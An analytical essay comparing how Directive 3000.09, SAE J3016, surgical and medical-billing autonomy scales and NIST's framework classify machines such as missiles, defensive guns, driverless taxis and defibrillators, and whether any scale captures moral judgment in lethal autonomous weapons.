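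A disputed case from Libya shows how hard it is to classify a weapon from outside. A 2021 United Nations report said that the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone, was used there against convoys and retreating fighters without a data connection to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drone was fully autonomous, but its manufacturer, STM, says a human operator carries out its precision strikes. A drone may continue towards a target that somebody chose before the link failed, so a missing connection does not prove full autonomy. In Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, the June 2025 drone attack on Russian airfields, operators selected the final target groups on their screens, and the drones could adjust their course after losing the signal. Those drones would probably be semi-autonomous under the directive. The Kargu-2's classification depends on whether a person had selected those particular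 convoys, which is still disputed.

If classification ignored intention, any drone with good recognition software might need senior review, even if crews never let it choose a target. But intentions can change after fielding, when a commander under pressure wants the weapon to do everything it can. The directive forbids commanders to use or modify a weapon beyond its exemption without specific approval, a rule that works only if commanders obey it and somebody checks. A hardware limit, or software that the crew cannot alter, would give stronger protection than a written rule.

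### What changed between 2012 and 2023

Older articles often quote the original directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), which received only administrative changes in 2017. The 2023 revision kept the three categories almost unchanged. It replaced "human-supervised" with "operator-supervised" and "human operator" with "operator", but both editions define an operator as a person, so a machine still cannot fill the role. Other changes in the revision can affect how a weapon is classified.

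| Subject | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Target selection | Determining that a target is to be engaged | Identifying a target for engagement |
| Specific target group | No definition | A discrete group; a class or model does not count |
| Exempt defensive weapons | Protect staffed installations and crewed platforms; may not select humans as targets | Also protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels, and may be located away from what they protect; may attack only materiel |
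| Lost communications | A semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform must not start choosing its own targets | No separate rule |
| Risks to non-targets | No separate item in the review | Officials check them before development |
| Waiver in urgent cases | Cannot remove the legal review | No such exception |

The revision tightened the rules by defining a specific target group, so that someone could no longer avoid review by calling "all tanks of this model" a group. It also loosened them by widening the defensive exemptions, so more autonomous weapons are exempt from review.

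The most significant omission from the 2023 text is the lost-communications rule, which required engineers to make sure that a drone cut off from its operator would not begin selecting targets. The text still lists degraded communications among the causes of failure that designers must guard against, and a drone intended to pick new targets when its link fails would be autonomous and need review. But it no longer explicitly requires designers to build in the safeguard, at a time when jamming is routine in Ukraine.

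The 2023 text no longer bars the deputy secretary from waiving the legal review, as the 2012 text did. This change matters less than it appears to, because a separate paragraph, which the waiver does not cover, still requires the armed services to conduct legal reviews of all these weapons. The 2023 text also makes a waiver easier to request, since any one of the reviewing officials may ask for it, whereas the 2012 text named the three reviewers jointly.

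The 2023 edition introduced the flow chart and a working group that advises on whether a weapon needs review. It also added requirements for weapons that use AI, including tests to confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram the weapons' algorithms. The directive therefore covers AI inside a weapon, contrary to a NOTUS report that it does not cover the use of AI or specific tests for it. The report is more accurate for AI that analyses data elsewhere in a military operation.

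### The overdue revision

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (5 June 2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. The order does not prescribe new definitions, but it calls for the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command. The update must also follow a broader policy that includes faster adoption and systems that people can control.

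No revised text appears to have become public by 4 December 2026, three months after the deadline. *Trump's AI mandate*, a Washington Examiner opinion article from the week the 90 days ran out, treated the update as still to come. The Pentagon has meanwhile moved ahead with the forces that would use such weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November set a target for a new command for drones and other uncrewed systems to begin operating by 1 October 2027. The department could have completed a revision without releasing it, but until a new text appears on its directives website, the January 2023 edition is the one to apply.

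Opinions differ on how much the revision matters. In a June letter to the Pentagon, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, asked what safeguards protect civilians in countries that host US forces, and how the department would prevent adversaries from manipulating weapons into harming civilians or friendly troops. He told NOTUS he feared the department would move too fast. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on the 2023 text, was less worried because he expects the military to insist on reliable weapons. He thought Congress should write into law the human role in decisions about force. A Senate defence bill, as it stood in June, would have made some of the directive's testing rules law and required the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons. The Pentagon could not then remove those duties by revising the directive.

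### Definitions outside the United States

Other organizations define autonomous weapons slightly differently. Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, has defined an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. After a person activates it, the weapon strikes when its sensors detect something that matches a general target profile, so the user does not choose the specific target or know exactly when and where the strike will happen.

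Like the Pentagon's definition, the Red Cross definition excludes the soldier's missile and includes the ship's gun and the radar hunter. They differ on mines. A mine that explodes under the weight of a vehicle fits the Red Cross definition well, but the Pentagon excludes it. The Red Cross definition also has no counterpart to "is intended to", so it is less clear whether it covers a drone that could operate autonomously but that its crew controls closely.

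Governments have discussed these weapons at the United Nations for more than a decade. A draft from the 2025 talks describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify or select a target, and engage it, without a human user intervening in those tasks. Because the definition doesn't require the weapon to select the target itself, it might cover some weapons that the Pentagon calls semi-autonomous, such as a missile that has to find a chosen tank again after launch. That depends on whether the operator's earlier choice counts as intervening. The draft was still under negotiation, so anyone who relies on it should give its date. The UN's 2023 *New Agenda for Peace* called for a binding treaty by 2026, but in July of that year Just Security found that the talks had still not met their main goals, partly because of disagreement over definitions.

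## What each scale measures, tested on the same systems

People disagree about what counts as an autonomous weapon partly because they use the word "autonomous" for several properties. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) separates three: the relationship between person and machine, the machine's complexity, and the decision people have given it. Though meant for weapons, these distinctions also help explain why a rating from one field means so little in another.

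### Three dimensions and three axes

The terms "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" describe the relationship between person and machine. Complexity ranges from a toaster's mechanical response to a robot that teaches itself to walk. A toaster and a mine are alike in both respects, since each works by a simple switch and neither waits for a person once set, but they differ in what the switch does. Scharre and Horowitz conclude that it is meaningless to call a machine autonomous without naming the function, and they cite a NATO policy document that recommended the term "autonomous functions" instead of "autonomous vehicles".

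They treat the three dimensions as independent. A missile with a better seeker is more complex, but a soldier still chooses the tank.

The *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (2007), an earlier attempt to measure autonomy in more than one way, scores a machine on three axes: the complexity of its missions, the complexity of its surroundings, and its independence from people. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sponsored the work, which began in 2003 with workshops for government laboratories, military users and contractors. The group first called the whole measure "levels of autonomy", but renamed it "contextual autonomous capability" and kept "autonomy level" for independence alone. It gave the example of a washing machine, which needs nobody during a wash but does not deserve a high rating for that.

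Each axis score is a weighted average of more detailed scores, such as the percentage of a mission that the onboard computers plan and carry out. NIST allows users to average the three axes into one index but warns that the result is probably too simple. Suppose each axis runs from 0 to 10 and has equal weight. A washing machine might score 9 for independence, 1 for its mission and 2 for its surroundings. A rescue robot that needs constant guidance through rubble might score 2, 4 and 6. Both average 4, so a fire department could not use the index to choose a machine for searching a collapsed building.

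The axes also overlap. NIST lists the need for independence among the things that can make a mission complex, so the same need can raise two scores. The group also had not settled how to measure the abilities that make a machine independent. The framework is more useful for showing what a single level omits than for producing precise ratings.

### What each scale records and ignores

Most of the rows in the table below are based on the two frameworks. The table compares SAE J3016, LASR, the American Medical Association's billing categories and Directive 3000.09.

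| Property | J3016 | LASR | Billing categories | Directive 3000.09 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the task | Yes, the main basis | Yes, split into planning, selecting and executing | Yes, as the interpreting left for the doctor | Only selecting and engaging targets |
| Fallback | Yes, separates Level 3 from Level 4 | Partly, at Levels 4 and 5 | Only whether a doctor can object or intervene | A duty for every weapon, which does not set the category |
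| Operating conditions | Only whether there are limits | No | No | Only where they keep a homing missile on its chosen target |
| Who chooses the object of the action | No | Partly, as who selects the plan | Partly, as who reaches the conclusion | Yes, the main basis |
| Severity of harm | No | No | No | Not in the category, though it affects senior review |
| Design intent or capability | Intent | Capability | What the output does in the patient's care | Capability for "autonomous", intent for "semi-autonomous" |

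J3016 covers only driving, and the directive's categories cover only the selection and engagement of targets. Within each field, the decision is roughly the same across machines, so the scale can sort them by the role people play in it. Between fields, the decision differs too, so "Level 4" and "autonomous" are not different amounts of one property.

NIST counts the time people spend interacting with a machine as one measure of its independence, but a machine can do most of a task without doing the part that matters most. Missiles, which NIST leaves out of its framework, show this weakness. According to Scharre and Horowitz, a cruise missile may fly for several hours after launch, so measured by time it does nearly everything itself. Under the directive it is still semi-autonomous, because a person chose its target before launch.

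The row on operating conditions shows how little the scales account for surroundings. A shuttle on a closed track and a taxi in city traffic can share a J3016 level, but NIST would score them differently for terrain, weather, light, radio interference and moving objects. Scharre and Horowitz have no separate dimension for surroundings, but they discuss surroundings as a source of risk, along with a weapon's destructive power and the size of the area it can patrol. A malfunctioning bomber can do far more damage than a malfunctioning machine gun, but that difference does not put them in different categories.

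A system's complexity has little effect on its classification on any of the four scales. Simple rules and machine learning can fall into the same billing category, and J3016 levels do not measure sophistication. LASR comes closest to measuring complexity, because its Level 2 covers "preprogrammed" actions.

The difference in the last row can change a machine's rating even when everyone agrees on the facts. A machine might have a highly autonomous mode that its owner never intends to use. LASR would rate the machine by that mode, while J3016 would rate the feature in use, according to its design. The Pentagon could field the machine as semi-autonomous, although it would also fit the definition of an autonomous weapon. Scharre and Horowitz proposed removing this overlap by writing "intended" into both definitions, but the 2023 directive kept "can" for autonomous weapons.

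### Five machines under four schemes

Taking the same five machines through all four schemes tests how much these differences matter. The exercise is the author's own reasoning by analogy, and its results have no official standing. Only the entries marked "actual" apply a scheme to a machine it covers. The others depend on these assumptions:

- For J3016, the task is the work that remains after a person has set the goal. SAE (2016) excluded decisions about "whether, when and where to travel" from the driving task, so the choice of a target or an operation is left out too.
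- For LASR, the plan is the way to reach that goal.
- For the billing categories, the doctor's conclusion stands for any decision about what to do.
- For the directive, the target is whatever a person sends the machine to act on or reach: an address, a tank, a bone or a dangerous heart rhythm.

| Machine | J3016 | LASR | Billing categories | Directive 3000.09 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxi | 4 (actual) | 4 or 5 | Autonomous, Level III | Semi-autonomous |
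| Fire-and-forget missile | 4, if it can end a failed flight safely | 2 or 5 | None | Semi-autonomous (actual) |
| Supervised defensive gun | 2 or 3, if the design relies on the sailor | 2 or 5 | Autonomous, Level III | Autonomous, operator-supervised (actual) |
| Plan-following surgical robot | 2 | 3 (actual) | Autonomous, Level I | Semi-autonomous |
| Implanted defibrillator | 0 or 4 | 2 or 5 | Autonomous, Level III (closest fit) | Autonomous |

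The taxi is semi-autonomous by the directive's test because the passenger chooses the address, even though it drives with nobody at the wheel. Scharre and Horowitz similarly say that an "autonomous car" is autonomous only for some functions. The cyclists that the taxi slows down for are closer to the hills and trees a cruise missile has to avoid than to its targets, because nobody sends a taxi out to find cyclists.

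The taxi could be at LASR Level 4, which allows a robot to request help, because it has remote assistants. However, its passengers don't approve its manoeuvres the way a surgeon would approve a plan.

The surgical robot is at J3016 Level 2, assuming the surgeon must watch the cutting and stop it if something goes wrong. A robot that reliably detected every problem and called the surgeon back in time would be closer to Level 3. Under the directive's test, the surgical robot is semi-autonomous because the surgeon has approved which bone it will cut and where. Its planning software resembles Level I of the billing categories, in which software makes a recommendation that a doctor accepts or rejects.

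The defibrillator's level depends on what counts as its task. If the task is keeping the heart beating, the device intervenes only briefly, much like automatic emergency braking, and is at Level 0. But SAE International excludes emergency braking partly because the driver's role does not change when it acts, and the patient has no comparable role, since paying attention does not keep a heart in rhythm. If the task is watching for dangerous rhythms and treating them, the device does all of it continuously and is closer to Level 4. The directive's test is easier to apply. The cardiologist chooses in advance which kind of rhythm to treat, as an operator might choose a model of tank, but the device picks the particular episode and so selects its own "target".

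The missile, the gun and the defibrillator could each be at LASR Level 2 or Level 5. They follow programmed rules, which suggests Level 2, but they act without anyone approving the particular response, which suggests Level 5. LASR's definitions assume that a surgeon chooses the plan for a preprogrammed robot, but a machine that must respond within seconds can follow programmed rules without a person choosing each response.

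The billing categories were made for software that interprets information. None applies to the missile, because the soldier reaches the conclusion and the missile only acts on it.

NIST's framework would divide the group differently again. The taxi and the defibrillator would both score high for independence, but the taxi would score much higher for the complexity of its surroundings. The defibrillator's narrow job would place it closer to the washing machine. The missile would get no score because NIST's definition of an unmanned system expressly excludes missiles.

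### The missile and the gun change places

Under J3016, the missile ranks above the gun. The missile is near Level 4 because it does all the flying, nobody can take over, and a person has only set the goal. The gun is near Level 2 or 3 because a sailor watches it and can stop it. Under the directive, the gun ranks higher, because it is classed as autonomous and the missile as semi-autonomous.

The directive does not rank its categories, so this is a reversal only if "autonomous" is ranked above "semi-autonomous". The names suggest that ranking, and it is correct in one respect, because an autonomous weapon performs a task that a semi-autonomous weapon leaves to its operator.

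If even one pair of machines ranks in opposite orders on the two scales, no accurate conversion table between the schemes can preserve rank. A table that converted Level 4 to "semi-autonomous" and Level 2 to "autonomous" would turn a higher rank into a lower one, and a table that converted them the other way round would misclassify both weapons.

The taxi and the gun form another such pair, with fewer doubtful steps because the comparison doesn't depend on what a missile does when its flight goes wrong. The taxi is Level 4 under SAE's definitions, and the gun is autonomous under the Pentagon's. The comparison still assumes that a passenger's address is like a soldier's target and that the sailor's supervision is like a driver's.

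### Other readings of "task" and "fallback"

The reversal depends on analogies that a critic could dispute on several points. The table shows how the missile and the gun rate under other readings of J3016.

| Reading | Missile | Gun | Order compared with the directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| The missile ends failed flights safely and the gun relies on its sailor | 4 | 2 or 3 | Reversed |
| The missile cannot always end a failed flight safely | No level fits | 2 or 3 | No comparison possible |
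| The sailor may intervene, but the gun's design does not rely on it | 4 | 4 | Tied |
| Choosing the target is part of the task | 2 at most | 2, 3 or 4 | Same order, or tied |

The missile's Level 4 rating is easy to challenge. In its current description of Level 4, SAE International says that human driving is "not needed to mitigate risk". Nobody can take control of a fire-and-forget missile even when it needs correcting, so the absence of a human fallback does not prove that the missile has its own. SAE treated the driving task and the fallback as separate functions and noted that a system able to do one may be unable to do the other. *Dynamic driving task fallback*, an entry in the EU-funded glossary Taxonomy for Connected Cooperative and Automated Mobility, repeats the 2021 rule that a system does not qualify for Level 4 if it can reach a safe stop in only some of the circumstances that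 require one.

Suppose smoke hides the tank and the missile loses track of it. If the missile disarms itself or steers into empty ground, it has performed something like a fallback. If it flies on and hits whatever is in front of it, neither the person nor the machine has performed a fallback, and J3016 has no level for that case.

The Department of Defense rule gives the Level 4 reading some support. It requires a weapon that cannot complete an engagement as intended to end it or request operator input. A missile with no communications link cannot request input, so it must end the attack. A missile that complies has a built-in response to at least some failures, but ending an attack in mid-air is less reassuring than parking a taxi, because the missile still has to come down.

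The analogy is also weak more generally, because a car can usually reduce the danger by stopping, but a defensive gun that stops firing may let a missile hit the ship, and a defibrillator that stops may leave the patient to die. The directive's definition of failure reflects this problem, stating that minimising failures does not mean "never engaging targets". A "minimal risk condition" may not exist for these machines, so any J3016 level above 3 fits them only loosely.

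The sailor's ability to stop the gun does not by itself make its rating too high. *Level of Driving Automation* reproduces SAE's table of roles, in which the user of a Level 4 feature need not perform the fallback but may do so, and may ask the system to disengage. A stop button therefore does not lower a car's level. By the same reasoning, the gun would drop to Level 2 or 3 only if its design relied on the sailor to prevent harm.

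The Pentagon's definition suggests that a sailor supervising a defensive weapon resembles a Level 2 driver, because the sailor must be able to step in before the damage becomes unacceptable. Scharre and Horowitz are less confident about what crews can do in practice. They count at least 30 countries that operate or are developing supervised defensive weapons, such as the Dutch Goalkeeper gun, and note that a crew may be too slow to prevent a wrong engagement. The crew can still stop the next one, and can disable the weapon by hand because it is on the same ship or base. Horowitz (2016) likewise places such close-in weapons under human supervision. If the sailor can only switch the gun off after a mistake, the sailor looks more like a passenger with a stop button than a Level 2 driver.

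On that reading, the missile and the gun are both at Level 4, so the reversal disappears. The conversion table still fails, because Level 4 would have to convert to both "semi-autonomous" and "autonomous".

The most promising way to make the schemes agree is to count the choice of target as part of the task, but J3016 would then no longer describe the vehicles it was written for. If choosing the target counts, the soldier does a large part of the task, so the missile falls to Level 2 or below. The gun finds and chooses its own targets, so it ranks at least as high. For consistency, choosing the destination would have to count as part of driving. The passenger would then be doing part of the driving, and a driverless taxi would fall below Level 4.

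A defender of this reading could say that a target is not like a destination. Choosing whom or what to attack is the central decision in an attack, whereas most people would say that a taxi driver does all the driving even when someone else names the address. That is a reasonable view of attacks, but it builds the directive's main test into the driving scale before comparing the two, so their agreement is unsurprising.

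The comparison with destinations is harder to apply to the gun. The tank is like a destination because a soldier chose it before the missile was launched. An incoming missile is more like a child who runs into the road, because it appears while the gun is operating and requires a response within seconds. J3016 includes responding to the child in the driving task but excludes choosing the destination. The directive uses "target selection" for both the soldier's choice and the gun's, so no single rule about including or excluding target selection will match J3016's boundary for both weapons.

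### Two weapons that hunt radars

Comparing two anti-radar weapons avoids the disputes over the sailor. The US HARM is a missile that homes in on radar signals, and Israel's Harpy also flies into radars. Scharre and Horowitz give the HARM a maximum range of 90 kilometres and a speed of more than 1,200 kilometres an hour, so it flies for about four and a half minutes. The Harpy can travel 500 kilometres at up to 185 kilometres an hour, so it has at least 2.7 hours to search.

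A HARM fired without a specific radar in mind would probably run out of fuel before finding one, so its crew has to select the radar first. A Harpy can fly longer, circling until some radar switches on. Scharre and Horowitz therefore classify the HARM as a weapon whose target a human chooses and the Harpy as one that chooses its own. They add that a loitering weapon's sensor and algorithm may be no more sophisticated than a guided missile's.

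J3016 offers no obvious way to separate the HARM from the Harpy. Suppose nobody controls either weapon in flight and both respond to failures in the same way. If that response is safe enough for Level 4, both are at Level 4, since both have limits on where and how long they can fly. If it isn't, neither fits any level. Under the directive, however, the HARM is semi-autonomous when its crew selects the radar, and there is a strong case that the Harpy is autonomous.

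This rules out even a conversion table that ignores rank, because the table would still have to give each level one category. Here, weapons that share a level, or that fit no level, fall into two different categories. Someone converting the ratings would have to look up who chose the radar, which amounts to classifying the weapons again from the start.

Scharre and Horowitz suggest names that would make such mistakes less likely. They would call the HARM "human-targeted" and the Harpy "self-targeted". These names describe only whether a person or the weapon chose the target, so "human-targeted" still fits a missile that flies itself to a radar.

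## Whether moral judgment has a place on any of the scales

Moral judgment means deciding what ought to be done by weighing moral reasons. An autonomy scale includes it only if a machine must weigh such reasons to move up a class. An autonomous weapon under Directive 3000.09 can select and attack targets without exercising moral judgment, even though the same choice would be among the gravest moral decisions a person could face. The Harpy, for example, dives at a radar because a signal matches its settings.

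### What the highest classes require

One of SAE International's guiding principles for the 2021 edition of J3016 was that it should be descriptive rather than normative. The standard covers the driving task, and its levels describe who does which part of it. Suppose a load falls from a truck, and a car must either swerve towards a cyclist or brake and risk being hit from behind. One car might estimate the likely injuries and choose the lesser harm, while another always brakes in its lane. Both can be at Level 4 or 5, because J3016 has no requirement about how a system chooses between harms. The standard also leaves out the decision whether to make the trip at all on an icy night, which many people would call a moral one.

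The surgical levels come closer to including moral judgment. Yang and colleagues wrote that a Level 4 robot can make "medical decisions", and some medical decisions are moral ones. For example, a surgeon removing a gallbladder may notice a suspicious growth on the liver of an unconscious patient who consented only to the first operation. The surgeon can take a sample, or close the wound and ask the patient later. A Level 5 robot would have to do one or the other without consulting a human. But the "key requirement" that Yang and colleagues give for full autonomy is technology that replicates an expert surgeon's sensorimotor skills, so a robot that followed a fixed rule, such as never taking a sample without consent, could still be at Level 5.

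Yang and colleagues also point out that a Level 5 robot, and possibly a Level 4 one, would be practising medicine, which the FDA does not regulate. They suggest that the FDA could certify the robot's safety and the medical establishment could license it as it does human surgeons. Because licensing bodies also hold doctors to ethical standards, the licence might include a moral requirement, but this would not change the robot's level of autonomy.

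Only the weapons document mentions judgment. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." People must exercise this judgment, because only a person can be an operator. The requirement applies equally to a missile locked onto one tank and a munition that searches for radars, so it can't be used to tell one category from another. A weapon counts as autonomous if it selects targets, however crudely.

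### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive does not define the phrase, but other clauses give it some content. The armed services must certify that they have trained operators to exercise this judgment. The controls must make clear which actions the operator performs and which the system will perform. Before a weapon that needs senior review is fielded, the reviewers must see a demonstration that its design, training and tactics allow the judgment. A design can allow judgment that nobody exercises, so the directive's separate duty of care matters too.

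The United States defended the phrase in April 2016 at talks in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The U.S. Delegation's *U.S. Supports Continued Substantive Discussion of LAWS in the CCW* (2016) argues that the relationship between person and machine extends throughout a weapon's development and use, and is "not limited to the moment of a decision to engage a target". The opening lines of another statement on the phrase, the U.S. Delegation's *CCW Treaty*, apply it to both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. According to Just Security, the US mission explained that the wording was deliberately vague because the right level of judgment changes with the setting. A 2018 US paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, calls "appropriate" a flexible term and says that no single level suits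 every case.

Opponents of autonomous weapons wanted a stricter standard. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2016) records its members' call for "meaningful human control" over the selection of targets and every individual attack. Suppose a commander sends a weapon like the Harpy to search a stretch of coast for two hours, after checking that no civilian radar operates there. Under the US standard, the commander may have exercised enough judgment by choosing the place and time, but under the campaign's standard, nobody controlled the attack because nobody considered the particular radar. If a hospital ship then sails into the area with its radar on, the commander will have made the judgment before the most important fact arose. The US standard can address this problem by requiring a shorter search or a communications link, but it does not specify when either is necessary.

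"Judgment" could refer to three things. Tactical judgment concerns whether an attack will work, legal judgment concerns whether the law permits it, and moral judgment concerns whether someone ought to carry it out even if it is lawful and would work. In *Army of None*, Scharre (2018) describes a case in which moral judgment differed from the other two. When he was a US Army Ranger in Afghanistan, a girl of about five or six walked around his sniper team's position with some goats, apparently reporting the team's location to Taliban fighters by radio. On his reading of the law of war, her scouting made her a lawful target. Shooting her might have protected the team. Nobody suggested it, because everyone present thought it would be wrong.

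The US documents emphasise tactical and legal judgment. *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018) identifies the key issue as ensuring that machines help carry out the intentions of commanders and operators. A machine could faithfully help carry out a commander's cruel intentions, so the law has to set a limit. The directive accordingly lists the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement. It also requires consistency with the department's "AI Ethical Principles", but these mainly concern how people manage the technology, requiring them to limit bias, understand how a system works, test it and be able to switch it off.

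Legal judgment still has a moral element. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) sets out the main duties: to distinguish civilians from combatants, to avoid disproportionate harm to civilians, and to take feasible precautions. Nobody can measure military advantage and civilian deaths in the same unit, so a commander applying the second duty has to decide how to weigh one against the other. The most reasonable reading of the directive's phrase is therefore that it requires legal and tactical judgment and allows moral restraint beyond what the law requires. Unlike a soldier in Scharre's position, a machine programmed to attack every lawful target cannot exercise that restraint.

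The word "levels" may also mislead a reader who knows J3016, because the directive does not list any levels of judgment. In a 2024 submission to the UN, the United States opposed defining autonomous weapons by "levels" of autonomy or by the sophistication of a machine's reasoning. It argued that the law is concerned with how people use a weapon and what they expect it to do. Congress may nevertheless create something like a scale. Draft legislation from the U.S. Senate (2026) would require the Pentagon to categorise autonomous weapons and military AI by the level of human judgment needed to reduce risks to its personnel and to civilians. Such a scale would rank the judgment required of people, which would depend on the danger.

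The Senate draft would also move a responsibility from the machine to people. The directive requires the department to build AI that can detect and avoid unintended consequences, while the draft requires human operators to retain that ability. This provision of the directive is the closest it comes to a moral requirement for a machine, although "unintended" refers to what people wanted rather than to what is right.

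The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill contains another version, which would require the department to "ensure personnel exercise" appropriate judgment, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. This is a stronger requirement than designing weapons to allow such judgment. The bill would also require "ultimate human responsibility", but NOTUS found that it does not describe what the judgment would involve.

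US targeting doctrine is changing what a person may have to judge. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that a revision approved in April 2026 anticipates systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them. The revision acknowledges that relying on AI alone "poses serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for ethical guidelines, but does not supply them. A person monitoring such a system can still reject a strike, but must do so at the machine's pace and usually from the information it presents. The White House order of June 2026 keeps commanders at every level accountable for strikes but does not specify how much thought they must give them.

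### Two schemes that rank moral capacity

Philosophers have proposed scales for the property that the three documents leave out. Moor (2006), in *The Nature, Importance, and Difficulty of Machine Ethics*, distinguished four kinds of ethical agent:

1. An ethical-impact agent has effects that people can judge morally. Moor's example was the robot jockeys that replaced enslaved boys in camel races in Qatar.
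2. An implicit ethical agent has safe or honest behaviour built into its design, as an aircraft's autopilot or a cash machine does.
3. An explicit ethical agent represents moral considerations and uses them to work out what to do.
4. A full ethical agent makes moral judgments and can justify them, as an adult human can. Moor associated this kind with consciousness, intentionality and free will, and left open whether a machine could ever be one.

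Moor's kinds of ethical agent do not correspond to the autonomy levels. A buried mine has an ethical impact but no safeguards, so it belongs to the first kind. A driverless taxi and an implanted defibrillator belong to the second because their engineers built in safeguards. A fire-and-forget missile that disarms itself after losing its target also belongs to the second kind, even though it is only semi-autonomous. None of these machines represents a moral consideration as such. The taxi brakes for a child because its software classifies the child as something to avoid, and it may not separately represent why hitting a child would be worse than hitting a bin.

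In *Moral Machines*, Wallach and Allen (2009) place systems on two axes, autonomy and ethical sensitivity, which is how far a system can detect and respond to morally relevant facts. A system low on both has operational morality, because its designers and users make all the moral decisions. A system further along has functional morality and can assess some moral aspects of its own actions. Full moral agency lies at the far end of both axes. Real systems are easy to find for three of the four combinations of high and low autonomy and ethical sensitivity.

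| Autonomy | Ethical sensitivity | System | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Da Vinci surgical robot | The surgeon commands every movement and makes every moral decision |
| High | Low | Russian drone used in Zaporizhzhia | Software reportedly chose the target by visual recognition |
| Low | High | MedEthEx, a research program | Weighs a doctor's duties to a patient but only gives advice |
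| High | High | None in service | The nearest examples are prototypes and simulations |

The drone hit a gas station on 6 July 2026 and killed three civilians. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) describes a New York Times investigation that found operators directed the drone towards the station and AI then selected a specific object, probably propane tanks. Investigators inferred this from the wreckage, so the degree of autonomy is uncertain. The low rating for ethical sensitivity is also an inference, but the report mentions nothing in the software that would have accounted for the people nearby.

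MedEthEx is at the opposite corner. Michael and Susan Anderson built it to advise on dilemmas such as whether to accept a patient's refusal of treatment or try to change the patient's mind. It compares duties to respect the patient's choice, to do good and to avoid harm, using a principle it derived from cases on which ethicists agreed. Because it responds only to the scores that users enter for these duties, its sensitivity is "high" only compared with other machines. A nurse would be sensitive to far more, such as signs that a patient was frightened.

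Chatbots that decline to help with a crime arguably belong between the corners. They respond to a wider range of moral considerations than MedEthEx does, and they move further along the autonomy axis when a company gives them tools to act on their own. Whether declining a request shows moral sensitivity or only a trained habit depends on what moral judgment requires.

### The argument that machines cannot judge

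Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, argue that machines cannot exercise moral judgment at all. They have in mind weapons more advanced than the guns that defend warships today, though the directive already classes some of those guns as autonomous. They make two arguments, and the first has these steps:

1. Deciding whom to kill in war requires moral judgment.
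2. No list of rules can capture moral judgment. It requires the ability to adjust principles and intuitions until they fit together, to perceive facts as moral considerations, to use moral imagination, or to have moral experiences.
3. Machines can follow rules but cannot have these abilities.
4. Machines therefore cannot replicate moral judgment, and deploying weapons with that aim is morally problematic.

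Rival moral theories support the second step. Mill, a utilitarian, thought that no rule of conduct could be free of exceptions. Kant's followers need judgment to decide how to fulfil a broad duty such as helping others. Ross thought that people have several basic duties and have to decide which matters most in each situation. Likewise, anyone applying a rule against "excessive" civilian harm has to decide what is excessive.

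The third step is more doubtful, because "following rules" can mean two things. When philosophers deny that rules can capture morality, they mean rules that someone could state and use as a guide. A neural network follows rules only in the sense that it performs fixed calculations on numbers set during training, which nobody wrote as moral instructions or could use as such. Even if moral judgment cannot be put into usable rules, a network might learn to match it from examples, much as people learn to recognise a face without being able to describe it precisely. Purves and colleagues could reply that the network still lacks moral experience, but the argument would then depend on whether machines can be conscious, and the claim about rules would add little.

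Purves and colleagues distinguish moral mistakes from empirical and practical ones. A soldier who thinks a shovel is a rifle makes an empirical mistake, while one who knows the facts but cares too little about a bystander makes a moral one. Purves and colleagues accept that machines may make fewer empirical and practical mistakes than people.

The distinction helps in assessing Ramos's (2026) argument against letting a machine decide whether to fire in close combat. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, he recalls leading a Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in August 2009. Twenty hours into a battle, radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was approaching, so he authorised them to fire. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos accepts that software comparing the sensor data might have led to a different outcome, but he still objects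 because "AI computes; it does not judge".

Ramos's mistake was one of fact, so it supports the need for better information more than his claim about judgment. The same is true of part of his example, in which a child crouching by a road might be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. What the child is doing is a question of fact, though a hard one because it depends on reading people's intentions. The moral question is what to do while the answer is uncertain. Ramos's conduct after his mistake is better evidence for his view. He immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his, and no weapon can take responsibility in that way.

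### Acting for the right reasons

The second argument by Purves and colleagues assumes, for the sake of argument, that a machine could make every choice as well as a good soldier or better. Its steps are:

1. Anyone who makes life-and-death decisions in war should act for the right reasons.
2. Acting for a reason requires certain attitudes. On one theory these are a belief and a desire, and on another the agent must regard some fact as a reason to act.
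3. Machines have none of these attitudes.
4. A machine's decision to kill is therefore morally deficient in at least one respect, even when it is the decision a good soldier would make.

Purves and colleagues support the first step with the example of a sociopathic soldier who obeys every rule but is unmoved by moral reasons. Most people would be uneasy about sending him to war, even if he never killed unlawfully. Armies sometimes recruit such people by accident, but Purves and colleagues think it would be much worse to deploy large numbers of them as a policy. Deploying an army of autonomous weapons would resemble that policy.

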